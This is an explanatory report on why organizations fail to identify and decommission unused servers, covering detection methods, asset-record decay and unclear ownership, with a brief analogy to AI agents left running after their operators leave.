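# Why organizations fail to find and switch off unused servers, and whether the same would happen with abandoned AI agents

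## What has to happen before an unused server is switched off?

A server is a computer that runs programs for other computers to use over a network, such as those for a company's payroll, website or email. Large organizations run thousands of servers in buildings called data centres, and some stay on for months or years after anyone last needed them. These unused servers, also called "comatose" or "zombie" servers, do no useful work but still draw power, take up space and tie up software licences. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, estimated in about 2009 that removing one server of the slimmest standard size saves about $2,500 a year: $500 in electricity, $500 in operating-system licences and $1,500 in hardware maintenance (Heslin, 2014, *Decommissioning as a Discipline*). Unused servers are also a security risk, because nobody is likely to install security updates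 on a machine that nobody thinks about.

A server can be physical or virtual. A physical server is a machine in a rack. A virtual machine is a computer defined in software, and several can share one physical machine, each with its own operating system. A cloud machine is usually a virtual machine rented from a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, which maintains the hardware. The customer can start one in minutes and keeps paying until someone stops it. An auditor may find a forgotten physical server by walking through a data centre, but can't find a forgotten virtual machine that way.

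### What counts as unused

"No useful work" is hard to measure. The US government's ENERGY STAR programme cites a definition from Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher then at Stanford University, and Jon Taylor of the consultancy Anthesis. In *New data supports finding that 30 percent of servers are ‘Comatose’* (2015), they counted a server as comatose if it had delivered no information or computing services for six months or more, excluding machines still waiting to enter service.

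Two years later, Koomey and Taylor (2017) described the measurement in detail in *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux*. Software sampled each machine every five minutes for activity in its processor, memory, network traffic, connections and users, then combined the samples into quarter-hours and marked each one active or inactive. A machine with activity in at least 5% of the quarter-hours (288 out of 5,760) counted as active, one with some activity below that level as idle, and one with no sign of activity as comatose. But 5,760 quarter-hours cover only 60 days, and six months contain about 17,500. Koomey and Taylor do not explain the gap, so the record behind some of the classifications may be shorter than the definition implies.

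Other tests classify a machine as idle much sooner. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, flags a rented machine if, over 14 days, its processor use peaks below 5% and its network traffic stays under 5 megabytes a day. A machine used only to produce quarterly accounts would be flagged in most fortnights, but it would not count as comatose under the six-month rule. The 14-day test is useful for finding machines to investigate, while the six-month rule gives better evidence that a machine is unused.

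Even six months of measurement can make an unused server look used, or a needed one look unused. Herrlin (2024), in *Guidance on Identifying Zombie Servers in Data Centers*, written at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, points out that virus scans, backups and software updates can keep a processor busy on a machine that serves nobody, so the machine is not counted as unused. Some virtual machines, on the other hand, are deliberately kept idle as a reserve for sudden demand.

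In the 2015 study, Koomey and Taylor found that 30% of nearly 4,000 physical servers met their definition. Koomey called the sample small in *Our latest research on comatose servers* (2015). It was also self-selected, because the servers were in five data centres whose operators had installed software from TSO Logic, which sells tools for finding this kind of waste. Those operators may have had more waste than most or watched it more closely, and we can't tell which from the data. When Koomey and Taylor added seven more facilities, the combined share was 25%, and about 30% of the virtual machines in the later sample were also comatose. In the four original facilities that stayed in the study, the share fell from 34% to 8% within a year, after managers had seen the figures. The estimate of 10 million unused servers worldwide is just 30% of a 2012 world total of 35 million. Newer surveys don't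 update the count. *AI workloads drive estimated cloud waste to 29%* (TechInformed) reports that 753 cloud managers and users surveyed by the software company Flexera in 2026 estimated that 29% of their cloud spending was wasted, but their estimate covers all avoidable spending and doesn't count servers. It is fair to say that a fifth to a third of company servers were unused in the mid-2010s, but we would be assuming that the same is true today.

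### From suspicion to removal

Decommissioning a server means confirming that it is unused, switching it off, and removing it along with its data and access rights. This takes weeks or months and involves many people. Companies organize the steps differently, but the processes they describe follow a common sequence.

**Somebody suspects the machine.** This is usually a member of the data-centre staff, a systems administrator or, in the cloud, whoever monitors the bill. That person needs a list of the existing machines and some sign that one of them is out of place. *Proactive Asset Decommissioning in Critical Facilities to Accelerate Energy Management and Sustainability* (Gala and Chatha, 2021) describes the signs that the US cable company Comcast used in a programme that grew out of a clean-up begun in late 2018. The main sign was that a machine had no owner in the configuration management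 database (CMDB), the organization's record of its equipment and software, who owns each item and how the items depend on one another. Staff also looked for machines whose status differed between records, machines off the network, and machines more than ten years old or no longer under a maintenance contract. The insurer Sun Life had a contractor spend three months walking the data-centre floor and comparing the machines there with the asset database.

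Many organizations have not started looking for unused servers. ENERGY STAR's *Identify and Remove Unused Servers* cites a survey published in 2010 by the Green Grid, an industry body, in which a third of IT managers had not yet tried to identify them.

A systems administrator has to confirm that the machine is unused by finding out what it is for and whether anything would stop working without it. Koomey and Taylor warn that processor and memory readings are not enough, and that the administrator also needs to see which users and systems send the machine traffic. ENERGY STAR advises that the machine is probably unused if the only traffic comes from the backup system, the antivirus server and the server that handles logins. A practitioner's guide published by the software company Red Hat also recommends asking around, since a colleague may rarely use the machine but still depend on it, for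 instance to build a report from its backup files.

The Green Grid survey gives some idea of what managers accept as proof that a server is unused. Of all those asked, 35% relied on application owners to tell them that an application was no longer in use, 22% on very low readings from monitoring tools, 9% on hearing no complaints after they switched a server off, and 1% on hearing none after an accidental outage. The most common proof was the owner's word, so in many organizations someone has to find the owner before anyone can confirm that a server is unused.

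**Somebody finds the owner.** The owner is the person or team who is responsible for the machine and can approve its removal. Operations staff normally look for the owner in the configuration management database (CMDB). Comcast listed six items it needed for every device: manufacturer, model, serial number, network address, application and application owner. A technician can read most of the first four off the machine. The application and its owner have to come from a record or somebody's memory, and without them staff don't know whom to ask for approval.

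Comcast wrote a separate seven-step procedure for devices without an owner. Staff searched other sources for an owner's name, inspected the machine, studied its power use and traffic, obtained approval to disconnect it, sent a mass message to the support and monitoring teams, and disconnected it from the network. If nobody had claimed it after 30 days, they removed it without an owner's consent.

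Several people may also have a claim on a single machine. New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) sets the security rules for the country's government systems, and its *System Decommissioning* (2025) has agencies identify the data owners and other stakeholders before they plan a removal. The team that runs an application may have no authority to destroy its data.

**Somebody approves the removal.** The owner's consent is often not enough. Many organizations have a change-management team that schedules changes to live systems so that they don't conflict. Dell, which has more than 120,000 servers of its own, has described its former process. Server owners submitted a request, and the change-management team reviewed requests once a week, checked for conflicts and for periods when all changes were forbidden, and then authorized the shutdown. Some requesters waited months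 before they could begin.

An approver needs to know who else would be affected, whether the machine could be brought back, and whether the law requires anyone to keep its data. In government, many people are involved. CMS, the US agency that runs the Medicare health-insurance programme, names seven roles with some responsibility for disposing of a system, including the system owner, the information owner, and officials for security, privacy and risk. Its records office keeps a record of each system's retention period and tells owners every year which systems are eligible for disposal.

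**Somebody switches it off.** This falls to systems administrators, and careful ones do it in stages so that they can undo it. They need a backup that they know works and a list of the people to warn. Ken Hess, a systems administrator, describes the routine at two companies where he worked. Staff notified everyone concerned and made a complete backup. They then unplugged the server from the network but left it running for two weeks to see whether anyone would complain, a step known as the scream test. If nobody did, they cut the power and left the machine in its rack for two more weeks. Hess writes that he sometimes had to reverse the process so that someone could recover a file. A month may be too short, because a server that somebody needs once a quarter can easily go unused for that long, and the complaint will then come after the hardware has gone.

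**Several teams remove what is left.** They take a physical server out of its rack, wipe or destroy its disks and dispose of it. Dell's manual process also included reclaiming storage, deleting backups and any virtual machines, and recycling network addresses. The whole process took 64 days on average. GCSB adds firewall changes, cancelled licences, an updated asset register and a signed certificate of completion. It also has agencies identify the access rights they must cancel. This last task is easy to skip, because credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that software uses to access other systems) take up no space, and they can remain valid after the machine that held them has been scrapped.

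Cloud customers have no hardware to remove, but the disks they rent may remain after the machine is gone. AWS now flags any disk that has been unattached for more than 32 days, but the customer still has to check each finding or pass it to the right owner.

Work piles up near the end of the process. At Comcast, the same people installed new equipment and removed the old, and queues formed at slow, risky tasks such as deleting firewall entries and unracking machines. Dell found that when a removal was left half-finished, someone could later switch the server back on, even though it was no longer connected to the application it had once served.

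### How moderate losses add up

An unused server is switched off only if every stage succeeds. If any stage fails, it stays on without anyone having to decide to keep it. As an invented example, suppose an organization has 100 unused servers and does a reasonable job at every stage. "Flagged" here covers both suspicion and confirmation, and "carried out" covers both the shutdown and the clearing up.

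| Stage | Share that passes | Servers still in the process | Servers lost here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as unused | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| Owner found | 70% | 42 | 18 |
| Removal approved | 60% | 25 | 17 |
| Removal carried out | 90% | 23 | 2 |

About 23 of the 100 unused servers are removed and 77 keep running, although no stage fails more than four times in ten. A manager who looked only at the last stage would see that the team completes nine out of ten approved removals, and might conclude that decommissioning works well.

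Fixing only one stage would leave most of the unused servers running. If monitoring flagged every unused server, 38 of the 100 would be removed instead of 23. Perfect ownership records alone would bring the number to 32, and perfect execution alone to 25. To remove 90, each of the four stages would have to succeed more than 97% of the time.

The example covers one round, but an organization can repeat the exercise each year. Three rounds at the same rates would remove 54 of the original 100 servers if chance alone decided which ones stayed on. The actual total would probably be lower, because a server with no recorded owner this year is likely to have none next year, and a manager who refused to approve a shutdown once will often refuse again. To the extent that the same servers stay on for the same reasons, later rounds achieve much less, while new unused servers are added. How far the total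 can rise therefore depends on why monitoring and records miss servers, why nobody can name an owner, and why people who could act hold back.

The same chain may apply to AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a database, with little or no human involvement between actions. It usually has its own credentials, and its operator is the person or organization that started it and can stop it. Like the owners of servers, operators change jobs, lose interest and close down projects, and an agent can stay enabled after its operator has gone. Somebody who notices such an agent might leave it running for the same reasons that people leave unused servers running, or might respond differently because the agent is still acting.

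## Why do monitoring and asset records fail to show which servers are unused?

Neither monitoring software nor asset records show whether anyone still needs a server. Monitoring software measures activity, but a server can be active without being useful, or useful even though it sits idle for weeks. An asset record lists what a machine is and who is supposed to be responsible for it, but its accuracy depends on people keeping it up to date.

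### Low activity does not mean disuse

Processor use is easy to collect, and 72% of IT managers in a Kelton Research survey said they used it to measure how efficient their servers were (Burt, 2009, *Unused Servers Cost Businesses $25B Annually*). But low processor use is normal even for servers that people need, partly because companies buy enough capacity for the busiest hour. Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2017), in *iCSI*, found that more than 90% of 200 virtual machines in one company's data centre used less than a fifth of their processor capacity, so a rule that flagged every machine below 20% would have flagged nearly all of them. *Coach* (2025), which draws on two weeks of readings from over a million virtual machines on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, calls low use "ubiquitous" in cloud platforms.

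A lower threshold still flags machines that somebody needs. A disaster-recovery server holds a copy of an important application and waits for the main one to fail, so on most days it does almost nothing. *Identifying Resources for Cloud Garbage Collection*, a 2016 study by Shen, Young and colleagues from Cornell University and IBM, gives this as the typical case of a productive machine with low use. Kim and colleagues point out that a machine on which somebody is editing text also uses almost no processor time.

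Monitoring can also make servers that work on a schedule look unused. *CLOUDADV* (2026), a study of how to choose the right size for cloud machines, notes that the recommendation tools from AWS and Microsoft apply percentile rules to a fixed period of past readings. A percentile rule ignores the highest few per cent of readings so that a brief spike doesn't distort the result. Suppose a server spends eight hours preparing the month-end accounts and does nothing for the rest of a 30-day month. Those eight hours are 1.1% of the month, so a 95th-percentile rule would ignore them even if it covered the whole month.

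Rules for detecting unused servers usually look back only seven days, according to *Optimizing IT FinOps and Sustainability through Unsupervised Workload Characterization*, a 2024 IBM study by Yang, Arora and colleagues. If a server runs a job once every 30 days, a seven-day check would miss the job on 23 of those days. A longer window would help, but detecting an annual job would take a year of readings, and unused servers would keep running in the meantime.

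### Unused machines can look busy

The background software that Herrlin warned about, such as virus scanners and backup programs, runs on most servers in a large company whether or not anyone uses them. Shen and colleagues tested its effect on 51 virtual machines in IBM's research division by training a classifier on processor, network and disk use alone. Most of the machines it identified as unused were unused, but it missed many other unused machines because background software made them look active. They expected such a classifier to do worse in an ordinary company, since the research machines ran less background software and included no disaster-recovery servers.

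Software makers can reduce false alarms by setting thresholds very low, but their tools then find almost no unused servers. Yang and colleagues applied the usual threshold rules to thousands of virtual machines at a company, and the rules flagged 1.1% of them. Their own method, which groups machines by patterns in their activity, flagged 35.6%. It also put 27.2% in a separate group that switched between active and inactive, including one machine that tended to be active at weekends.

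We can't tell how many of the 35.6% were really unused, because Yang and colleagues had no confirmed list to check against. They considered the figure reasonable because earlier studies, including Koomey and Taylor's, had found that around 30% of servers were unused. But a similar total from other companies doesn't show that the method picked the right machines. Because this method, too, looks back seven days, it would count a server used only at month-end as unproductive for most of the month.

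### Why connections are a better sign

Servers exist to answer requests from people or other machines. A virus scan uses processor time even if nobody has requested anything from the server, so logins and network connections are better evidence of use than processor activity. Koomey wrote that improved measurement of network traffic had finally made it possible to find unused servers automatically.

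Counting connections is not enough to identify unused servers, because two abandoned servers may still exchange data with each other. Shen and colleagues built a tool called Pleco that works like a garbage collector, the routine that frees memory a program can no longer reach. Pleco maps which machines depend on which, using logins, network traffic and settings files in which one machine names another. It then starts from the users and outside applications, follows the connections from machine to machine, and marks any server it can't reach as unused. It would flag both abandoned servers, because no user connects to either.

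Some connections are out of date, so Pleco grades them. A login from yesterday gets a high grade, and a session left unused for over a week gets a lower one. Pleco removes the weakest connections first, and the machines that nobody can then reach are the strongest candidates for removal. It also compares the result with each machine's activity and lowers its confidence if they do not match.

Pleco found all 18 unused machines among the 51. It also flagged as unused seven machines that people were using, mostly because it didn't recognize the applications on them. Six of the seven machines it flagged with high confidence were unused, as were 12 of the 18 it flagged with medium confidence.

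In a larger test, Kim and colleagues collected data from 750 virtual machines in IBM's data centres every four hours for four weeks. Working machines averaged 2.3 connections to other machines and inactive ones 0.5, so connections help to separate the two. But about 30% of the working machines had no outside connections. Such a machine might store important files, or run a website and its database together so that it doesn't need to contact another server. Pleco wrongly flagged 115 of the 750 machines as inactive.

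Kim and colleagues' own system, iCSI, wrongly flagged 47 machines as unused. It infers each machine's purpose from the programs running on it, then chooses which signs of use to check. For a developer's machine it checks logins and programming tools, and for a backup server it gives more weight to network traffic and storage programs. It also checks whether a machine that looks inactive is connected to an active one, which alone cut the number of wrongly flagged machines from 69 to 47.

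These signs are harder to collect than processor readings because iCSI has to run a script inside every machine. IBM could do this because it owned the data centres and the users were its own employees. Kim and colleagues note that privacy concerns would generally prevent a public cloud provider from doing the same. Even inside IBM, European data-protection rules led them to collect data only from machines with owners in the United States. Cloud customers can install such a tool on their own machines, but only on those they know about.

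Both IBM studies relied on owners to say which machines were in use, and the owners made mistakes. In Shen and colleagues' study, owners at first described eight of the 18 unused machines as productive, and only one of the 33 working machines as unused. They corrected their answers over several rounds, helped by Pleco's display of what was running on each machine. The sample is small, but these mistakes weaken the most common proof in the Green Grid survey, an owner's word that an application is no longer in use. An owner who has forgotten what a machine does seems more likely to keep it than to give it up. Such mistakes also mean that some of the 47 machines counted as wrongly flagged by iCSI may have been unused.

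### Why many flagged machines are still in use

Even a fairly accurate test produces many false alarms, because most servers are in use. Suppose 150 of an organization's 1,000 servers are unused, and a test flags 90% of the unused servers and 5% of the rest. It will correctly flag 135 servers and wrongly flag about 43 of the 850 in use. The administrator gets a list of 178 machines, about one in four of which is still in use, and can't tell from the list which ones those are.

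The proportion depends on how many servers are unused to begin with. The table shows the same invented test applied to the unused shares of 34% and 8% that Koomey and Taylor measured before and after managers in four facilities acted, and to two other shares.

| Unused servers among 1,000 | Unused and flagged | In use but flagged | Share of flagged servers still in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 306 | 33 | 10% |
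| 150 | 135 | 43 | 24% |
| 80 | 72 | 46 | 39% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 73% |

The test is equally good in every row, but a flagged machine is less likely to be unused as the clean-up progresses. At the start, nine in ten flagged machines are unused, so staff can be fairly bold. When only 20 unused servers remain, nearly three in four flagged machines are in use. An administrator who keeps investigating machines that turn out to be in use may reasonably stop trusting the list. Staff can avoid some of this wasted work by recording which machines they have checked, but they will eventually need to check them again, because a server in use last year may be unused now.

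The hypothetical test is also more accurate than the real ones at IBM. Pleco wrongly flagged seven of 33 working machines as unused, or 21%. iCSI's published error rates imply that it wrongly flagged about 10% of working machines and identified about 64% of inactive ones. At iCSI's rates, the organization with 150 unused servers would get a list of 96 unused machines and 85 that people were using, so nearly half the list would be wrong.

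A stricter rule would flag fewer working servers by mistake. If the invented test wrongly flagged 1% of them instead of 5%, only about one flagged machine in 17 would be in use. But strict rules also tend to miss more unused servers. iCSI's first rule counts a machine as inactive only if it has had no restart for six months and no logins for three months, and had no significant programs running and no outside connections while the system was collecting data. In a sample of 70 machines, Kim and colleagues found that these conditions caught only 5% to 7% of the inactive ones.

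A second check on the flagged machines works well if it makes different mistakes from the first. Checking logins after processor use would show that the machine running the text editor is in use. It may not help with a disaster-recovery server, which can have a quiet processor and no users because it is on standby. For those machines, an administrator has to find out what the server is for by looking in the records or asking someone.

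### How often anyone looks

All of this assumes that somebody runs a test. The surveys on whether anyone does are old, and companies with products to sell funded or presented several of them.

Burt reported that in the Kelton survey, published in October 2009, 83% of managers said they did not have a good grasp of how much their servers were used. Although 72% said that at least 15% of their servers did nothing useful, 63% relied on manual checks or trial and error to find unused ones, or waited until a system broke down. The software company 1E commissioned the survey with the Alliance to Save Energy, a campaign group, and 1E's chief executive used the results to argue for better information on servers.

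Hawkins (2011) reported the results of the Green Grid survey in *Determining the Implication of Unused Servers and How They Can Be Addressed*. Four-fifths of data-centre operators did not routinely look for unused servers, and those who did found that 10% of their servers were unused on average. The finding that a third of IT managers had never tried to identify unused servers appears to come from the same survey. If so, nearly half had looked at some point but did not do so routinely. Hawkins and Blackburn, who wrote the Green Grid's own analysis, *Unused Servers Survey Results Analysis*, both worked for 1E.

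The 10% is well below the 25% that Koomey and Taylor measured a few years later. Regular checks may have kept the number down, as the fall to 8% in their four facilities suggests. The operators may also have missed many of their unused servers, particularly if they relied on processor use to identify them.

In the Uptime Institute's 2014 survey, 45% of respondents ran no scheduled audits for unused servers, and most respondents did not think such servers were a serious problem in their organizations. In *Companies Starting to Take Server Utilization Rate More Seriously*, Stansberry (2015), who worked for the institute, saw this combination as denial. He did not report how many people gave both answers, so many of the unconcerned may have checked and found few unused servers. But some had probably assumed, without checking, that they had no problem.

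*Tools to watch and improve power use by IT are underused* (Donnellan and Dietrich, 2024) reports on a July 2023 Uptime Institute survey. More than half of the 349 organizations that answered the question did not track how much their servers were used, and 52% did not track their servers' average power use. Without utilization and power data, an organization can still audit its servers by hand, but it can't run even the basic threshold test. Only 46% of operators had a target for raising server use, although the figure was 60% among the 40 facilities with the largest power capacity. Donnellan and Dietrich do not report on scheduled audits, so we can't compare their figures directly with the 45% from 2014.

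There is little sign of progress since then. Computer Weekly reported that, in the institute's 2025 survey of 800 data-centre owners and operators, collection of nearly all kinds of sustainability data had stalled or fallen over the previous year. Those data cover far more than unused servers, but an organization that stops collecting energy data is unlikely to be looking harder for idle machines.

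### How records go out of date

An organization that doesn't monitor its servers might still find unused ones in its CMDB. For instance, if a company closed a payroll application two years ago, any machine the CMDB still links to it is worth checking. This works only if somebody recorded the machine, linked it to the right application and noted that the application had closed.

Staff type some CMDB entries by hand, often when they install a machine. Discovery software adds others by scanning the network on a schedule and recording the devices it finds. A CMDB can also copy data from other systems, such as a cloud provider's list of the customer's machines. Atlassian, which sells CMDB software, recommends automating as much of this as possible, but notes that people may still have to enter some details, including the owner's name.

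Discovery software can confirm that a machine exists, but not that anyone needs it, because an unused server responds to a scan just as a busy one does. People also have to decide what belongs in the asset database. AWS's *Ask not what your CMDB can do for you* warns that a company that records everything will fill its database with redundant servers and forgotten scripts, while a company that records too little will miss the components it needs to trace an outage.

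Asset records become wrong when equipment changes and nobody updates them. AWS lists the usual cases: staff retire a server but leave it in the records, rename an application without changing its entry, or move a system to the cloud and keep the old entry. Discovery software catches some of these errors, since a scrapped server stops responding to scans. But a server also stops responding if someone unplugs it for a month or moves it behind a firewall, so a cautious administrator won't delete an entry just because a scan gets no response.

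### Records without machines and machines without records

A configuration management database (CMDB) may list a server that somebody scrapped years ago, or omit one that is still running. Auditors find the first kind of error by looking for the machine listed in each record (a "book-to-floor" check), and the second by looking for the record of each machine (a "floor-to-book" check). An organization that does only book-to-floor checks will not find machines missing from its records.

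Gala and Chatha write that Comcast began its clean-up by comparing every physical device at every site with the records, then reconciling the result with the CMDB to find the owners.

An asset record for a server that is gone wastes time and inflates the server count, which can lead a company to pay for licences or maintenance it no longer needs. A server missing from the records is harder to deal with because it won't appear in reports on ageing equipment or servers without owners, and nobody working from the records will ask its owner whether it is still in use.

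Comcast also found servers that somebody had marked "decommissioned" in its records but that had never left the data centre. Anyone who filtered the list for servers still in service would miss them. Comcast changed its software so that nobody could set this status, or separate a device from its application in the CMDB, without a valid request to remove the machine. This meant every machine kept an owner until it was gone. By 2021 the company had removed more than 12,000 servers, including hundreds of abandoned ones.

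Staff cannot find virtual machines by walking through a data center, so they have to compare the CMDB with the list held by the cloud provider or by the software that runs the virtual machines. Those lists are usually complete for the accounts that staff know about, but an employee may have opened another account without telling the IT department. Virima's *CMDB Statistics* states that when organizations first scan several sources at once, they often find such accounts, along with applications still running after their planned removal date. Virima sells scanning software, so it has a reason to stress these discoveries, but Comcast found the same problem in its racks.

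### Why the people who update the records gain little

Correcting an asset record may take only a few minutes, but someone else usually benefits. The engineer who retires a server already knows it is gone, and the person who needs the correct record may be an auditor or a new colleague two years later. Unless a manager makes the update part of the job, the engineer has little reason to do it before starting the next task.

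Many IT departments give nobody clear responsibility for keeping entries current in the configuration management database (CMDB), their record of IT assets, according to *CMDBの改善を足掛かりにサービス・デリバリ強化を図る* (2024), a Japanese summary from the research firm Gartner (the title means roughly "strengthening service delivery, starting with a better CMDB"). The summary also reports that organizations often ignore these records when they enforce their rules on changes to IT systems. *Build and Maintain a Valuable CMDB by Adopting a Product Management Mindset* (Lichucki, 2024), also from Gartner, adds that a CMDB usually stops being a priority once the project to build it is over.

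Poor records then discourage people from using them. Forrester's *“CMDB” Is Dead* describes companies that fill their CMDBs with detailed technical data, let it go stale and wonder why engineers ignore it. An engineer fixing a fault sensibly logs in to the machine to see its current settings, so the people best placed to notice a wrong entry rarely see it. They have even less reason to look up a machine that nobody uses, because they are never called to fix it.

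Some people are worse off when records are accurate. Carlos Casanova, writing for people who run CMDB projects, warns that an early supporter may turn against the project when a comparison with the official records is about to reveal serious errors in the data they have been reporting to senior managers. A central database may also make other teams' own records unnecessary, and those teams could lose the staff who maintain them.

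### How accurate the records are

Most figures on CMDB accuracy come from companies that sell products to improve it. BetaNews' *Nearly half of enterprises face increased cost* reports a 2024 YouGov survey for Oomnitza, which sells software for tracking IT equipment. In the survey, 56% of companies put the accuracy of their CMDB at 85% or less. BetaNews does not give the sample size or explain how the companies made their estimates, which would be guesses for any company that had never compared its CMDB with its machines.

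The meaning of "85% accurate" also depends on whether a manager counts items or devices. Comcast wanted six items of information for each device. If each item were right 85% of the time and errors were independent, only 38% of devices would have all six right.

BetaNews' *Poor data quality is hindering AI adoption* reports bleaker results from a survey by Device42, which sells software that maps companies' IT equipment. Only 17% of the IT leaders surveyed said their CMDB was fully accurate and in regular use, and 58% lacked confidence in their view of their own systems. The 17% is a poor guide to accuracy because the other 83% would include companies whose database was nearly perfect, or perfect but seldom used.

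These surveys suggest that errors are common, but they don't measure how many unused servers go unnoticed as a result. Errors are probably concentrated on neglected machines, since staff are more likely to correct the entry for a server they use regularly. Suppose 50 of an organization's 1,000 records are wrong, and 40 of those 50 belong to its 150 unused servers. The CMDB would be 95% accurate overall, but 27% of the entries for unused servers would be wrong, compared with about 1% for the rest. Atlassian advises companies not to chase the last 4% of accuracy because it costs more than it is worth. That may be good advice for handling faults, but many of the errors that keep a company from finding unused servers could be in that 4%.

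Software companies often quote a much worse figure from Gartner, but they don't agree on what it is. Atlassian refers to an "infamous statistic" that 80% of CMDB projects add no value to the business. Infoblox, which sells network software, says that 75% of CMDB projects fail to meet expectations. Devoteam, a consultancy, says that 70% to 80% of organizations fail to build a proper CMDB. Splunk's *CMDBs Explained* puts the share of organizations that get meaningful value at about 25%. All four credit Gartner, but none names a report, year or sample alongside the claim. They also describe different outcomes, since a CMDB can fall short of expectations and still be of some use.

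Gartner's public summaries from 2024 don't give a failure rate for CMDBs. Lichucki writes that companies often attempt CMDBs but that they are "rarely effective", and Williams (2024), in *3 Steps to Improve Your CMDB for Enhanced Service Delivery*, lists the weaknesses that managers should address. Ivanti's *3 Steps to Improve IT Service View CMDB Data Quality* promotes a named Gartner report with a figure of 99%, but that is a forecast about organizations that use CMDB software "through 2024", not a count of failed projects. The 75% or 80% may come from a study among the reports that Gartner sells. Until somebody identifies it, the figures are only evidence that dissatisfaction with CMDBs is widespread.

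Good records can help. IDC's *The Dirty Secret of AI in ITSM* (2026) describes a financial company that spent 18 months correcting and extending its CMDB, then checked it before renewing a support contract. The company found 50 virtual machines that had been off for more than 90 days and 15 terabytes of storage with no active data. Removing them saved €4,000 a month. The virtual machines were off, so they were easier to spot than a server that is still running and backing up every night.

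The company treated the servers as safe to remove because the CMDB listed no business owner and no dependent applications for them. That was reasonable after 18 months of work on the records. In a CMDB that people have stopped updating, a blank owner field may only mean that the last owner left and nobody entered a new one.

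## Why can nobody say who owns a server?

Many asset records have room for only one owner, but several people can have a reasonable claim to the same server. Suppose a marketing manager requests a server to run a website for a competition. A colleague pays for it from the events budget. An infrastructure team starts the server and installs its updates. A web developer writes the site, and a sales analyst sets up a report that copies the entrants' addresses from the server every Friday. If a technician asks two years later who owns the server, each of them could truthfully name someone else.

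### What "owner" can mean

Each of these people knows something different about the server, and each can lose their connection to it in a different way.

| Who the owner might be | What they can usually say | What breaks the link |
|---|---|---|
| The person who asked for the server | Why the organization wanted it | The project ends or the person changes jobs |
| The person who pays for it | What it costs | Finance merges the budget with another |
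| The team that runs it | Which software it runs | Managers reorganize the team |
| The person whose application is on it | What the application does | Another system replaces the application |
| The people who depend on it | What they would lose without it | Nobody recorded that they use it |

Removing a server safely takes both knowledge and authority, but people often have only one of the two. The colleague who controls the events budget can stop paying for the server but may never have heard of the Friday report. The analyst knows about the report but can't approve a shutdown. If a technician asks only the marketing manager, the manager may sincerely say that the competition is over and the server can go.

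*Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook handled this problem. It defines an item's owner as the set of people who take responsibility for it, which may be one person or a whole department. It also notes that this set can vary with the purpose. For example, the people who should review a change to a program may not be the ones who should respond when it fails.

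Some organizations therefore record more than one owner. *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) cites CMDB software with separate fields for who owns, manages and supports an item, and AWS guidance that recommends separate owner tags (labels that customers attach to things in the cloud) for separate responsibilities. These records are more accurate when first filled in, but staff then have several names to keep up to date instead of one.

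### How each link breaks

Many servers lose their owner when a project ends. CIO's *Are comatose servers your next big IT headache?* (2015) gives the invented example of "Project X", for which an IT team set up servers in 2005. Ten years later, the executive who championed the project has left the company, and the IT team's members have left or moved to other teams. The trade magazine Mission Critical describes projects that stop before anyone finishes configuring the server, and one-off projects whose servers stay in the rack but are never reused. The people who requested these servers have little reason to give them back.

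A business manager may move a project to an outside company and forget to tell the IT department, especially if few of its staff were involved. The administrators then go on maintaining a server whose users have left.

It used to be easier to find out who paid for a server. A CIO article points out that a physical server needed a purchase order, a delivery and an inventory entry, so the finance department had a record of it even if the requester had gone. The article suggests going through old invoices to work out which machines a company bought and for whom. Setting up a virtual machine takes minutes and doesn't involve the finance department. The cloud provider's bill may show only which account the machine belongs to, and dozens of people may use that account.

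Reorganizations break the link between a system and its owner even when nobody leaves the company. In *Improving Code Ownership at Yelp*, Yelp (2021), the US review site, explains that it once let people name an engineer, a team or a department as the owner of software. Engineers then changed teams, and some of the teams had never formally existed. Staff struggled to match an owner recorded as "Super Friends plus Julia" to any real team. Yelp now accepts only official engineering teams, takes each team's details from its personnel software, and regularly checks that the team's chat channel and task list are still in use. If they aren't, its software sends the manager a request to fix the problem.

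LinkedIn made a similar change, assigning its systems to groups called Crews instead of individuals, because employees change teams more often than they change employers, according to DPE's *Pursuit of Universal Ownership*, the summary of a conference talk. A record that names a team stays correct when one member moves, but someone still has to update it when the team splits or closes. Yelp built a web page where managers can transfer everything their team owns to another team.

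A merger can cause the same trouble on a larger scale. The buyer takes over a second set of records, and within a year or two many of the departments listed in them may have been renamed or closed. Staff from the acquired company would know what the old names meant, but they are the most likely to lose their jobs in the merger.

Shared accounts and automated scripts can keep a server from ever being linked to a person. A cloud provider's audit log records which account gave the command to create a machine. If six administrators share a login, the log can't show which of them created the machine. Often no person gave the command directly, because a program created the machine after a developer changed a settings file. Gilat and colleagues note that the recorded creator is therefore often a temporary role or an automated process. An investigator then has to trace the process back to the change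 or request that started it and find out who made it.

The investigator also has to look before the records expire. The AWS audit records that Gilat and colleagues used went back only 90 days. A server that meets Koomey and Taylor's definition of comatose has done nothing useful for at least six months, so its creation can't appear in a 90-day log. Unless the organization has kept older logs, the best evidence of who created the server will be gone before anyone can establish that it is unused.

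### How Facebook inferred owners

Facebook couldn't rely on employees to keep ownership records up to date by hand. Ahlgren and colleagues counted a few hundred types of software asset, including program files, database tables, settings and virtual machines. Some types had millions of items, and possible owners included thousands of individuals as well as the groups that take turns responding to failures.

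Owners also changed often. Facebook recorded about 10,000 changes of owner in four months among about 100,000 scheduled data-processing jobs, so up to a tenth of the jobs got a new owner in that time. Some of these changes came from Facebook's effort to correct its ownership records, which produced several hundred changes on some days, so the normal rate was probably lower.

Ahlgren and colleagues concentrated on whether the recorded owner was the most suitable one. They were less worried about items with no owner, since companies usually have a procedure for passing these up to a manager until somebody takes them. A count of blank owner fields would miss a recorded owner who left the team three years ago, or a manager who took over 500 items in a reorganization and may know nothing about most of them.

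Their system, Ownesty, suggests an owner for an item based on evidence of who has worked with it. It combines activity logs, such as the log of a database administration tool, with details of the item and its current owner. It learns from earlier cases in which employees accepted or rejected a suggested owner. It can often find between three and 100 plausible candidates for an item, which it then ranks. Ahlgren and colleagues favoured simple models, mainly decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, because employees need to understand the reason for a suggestion before they accept or reject it.

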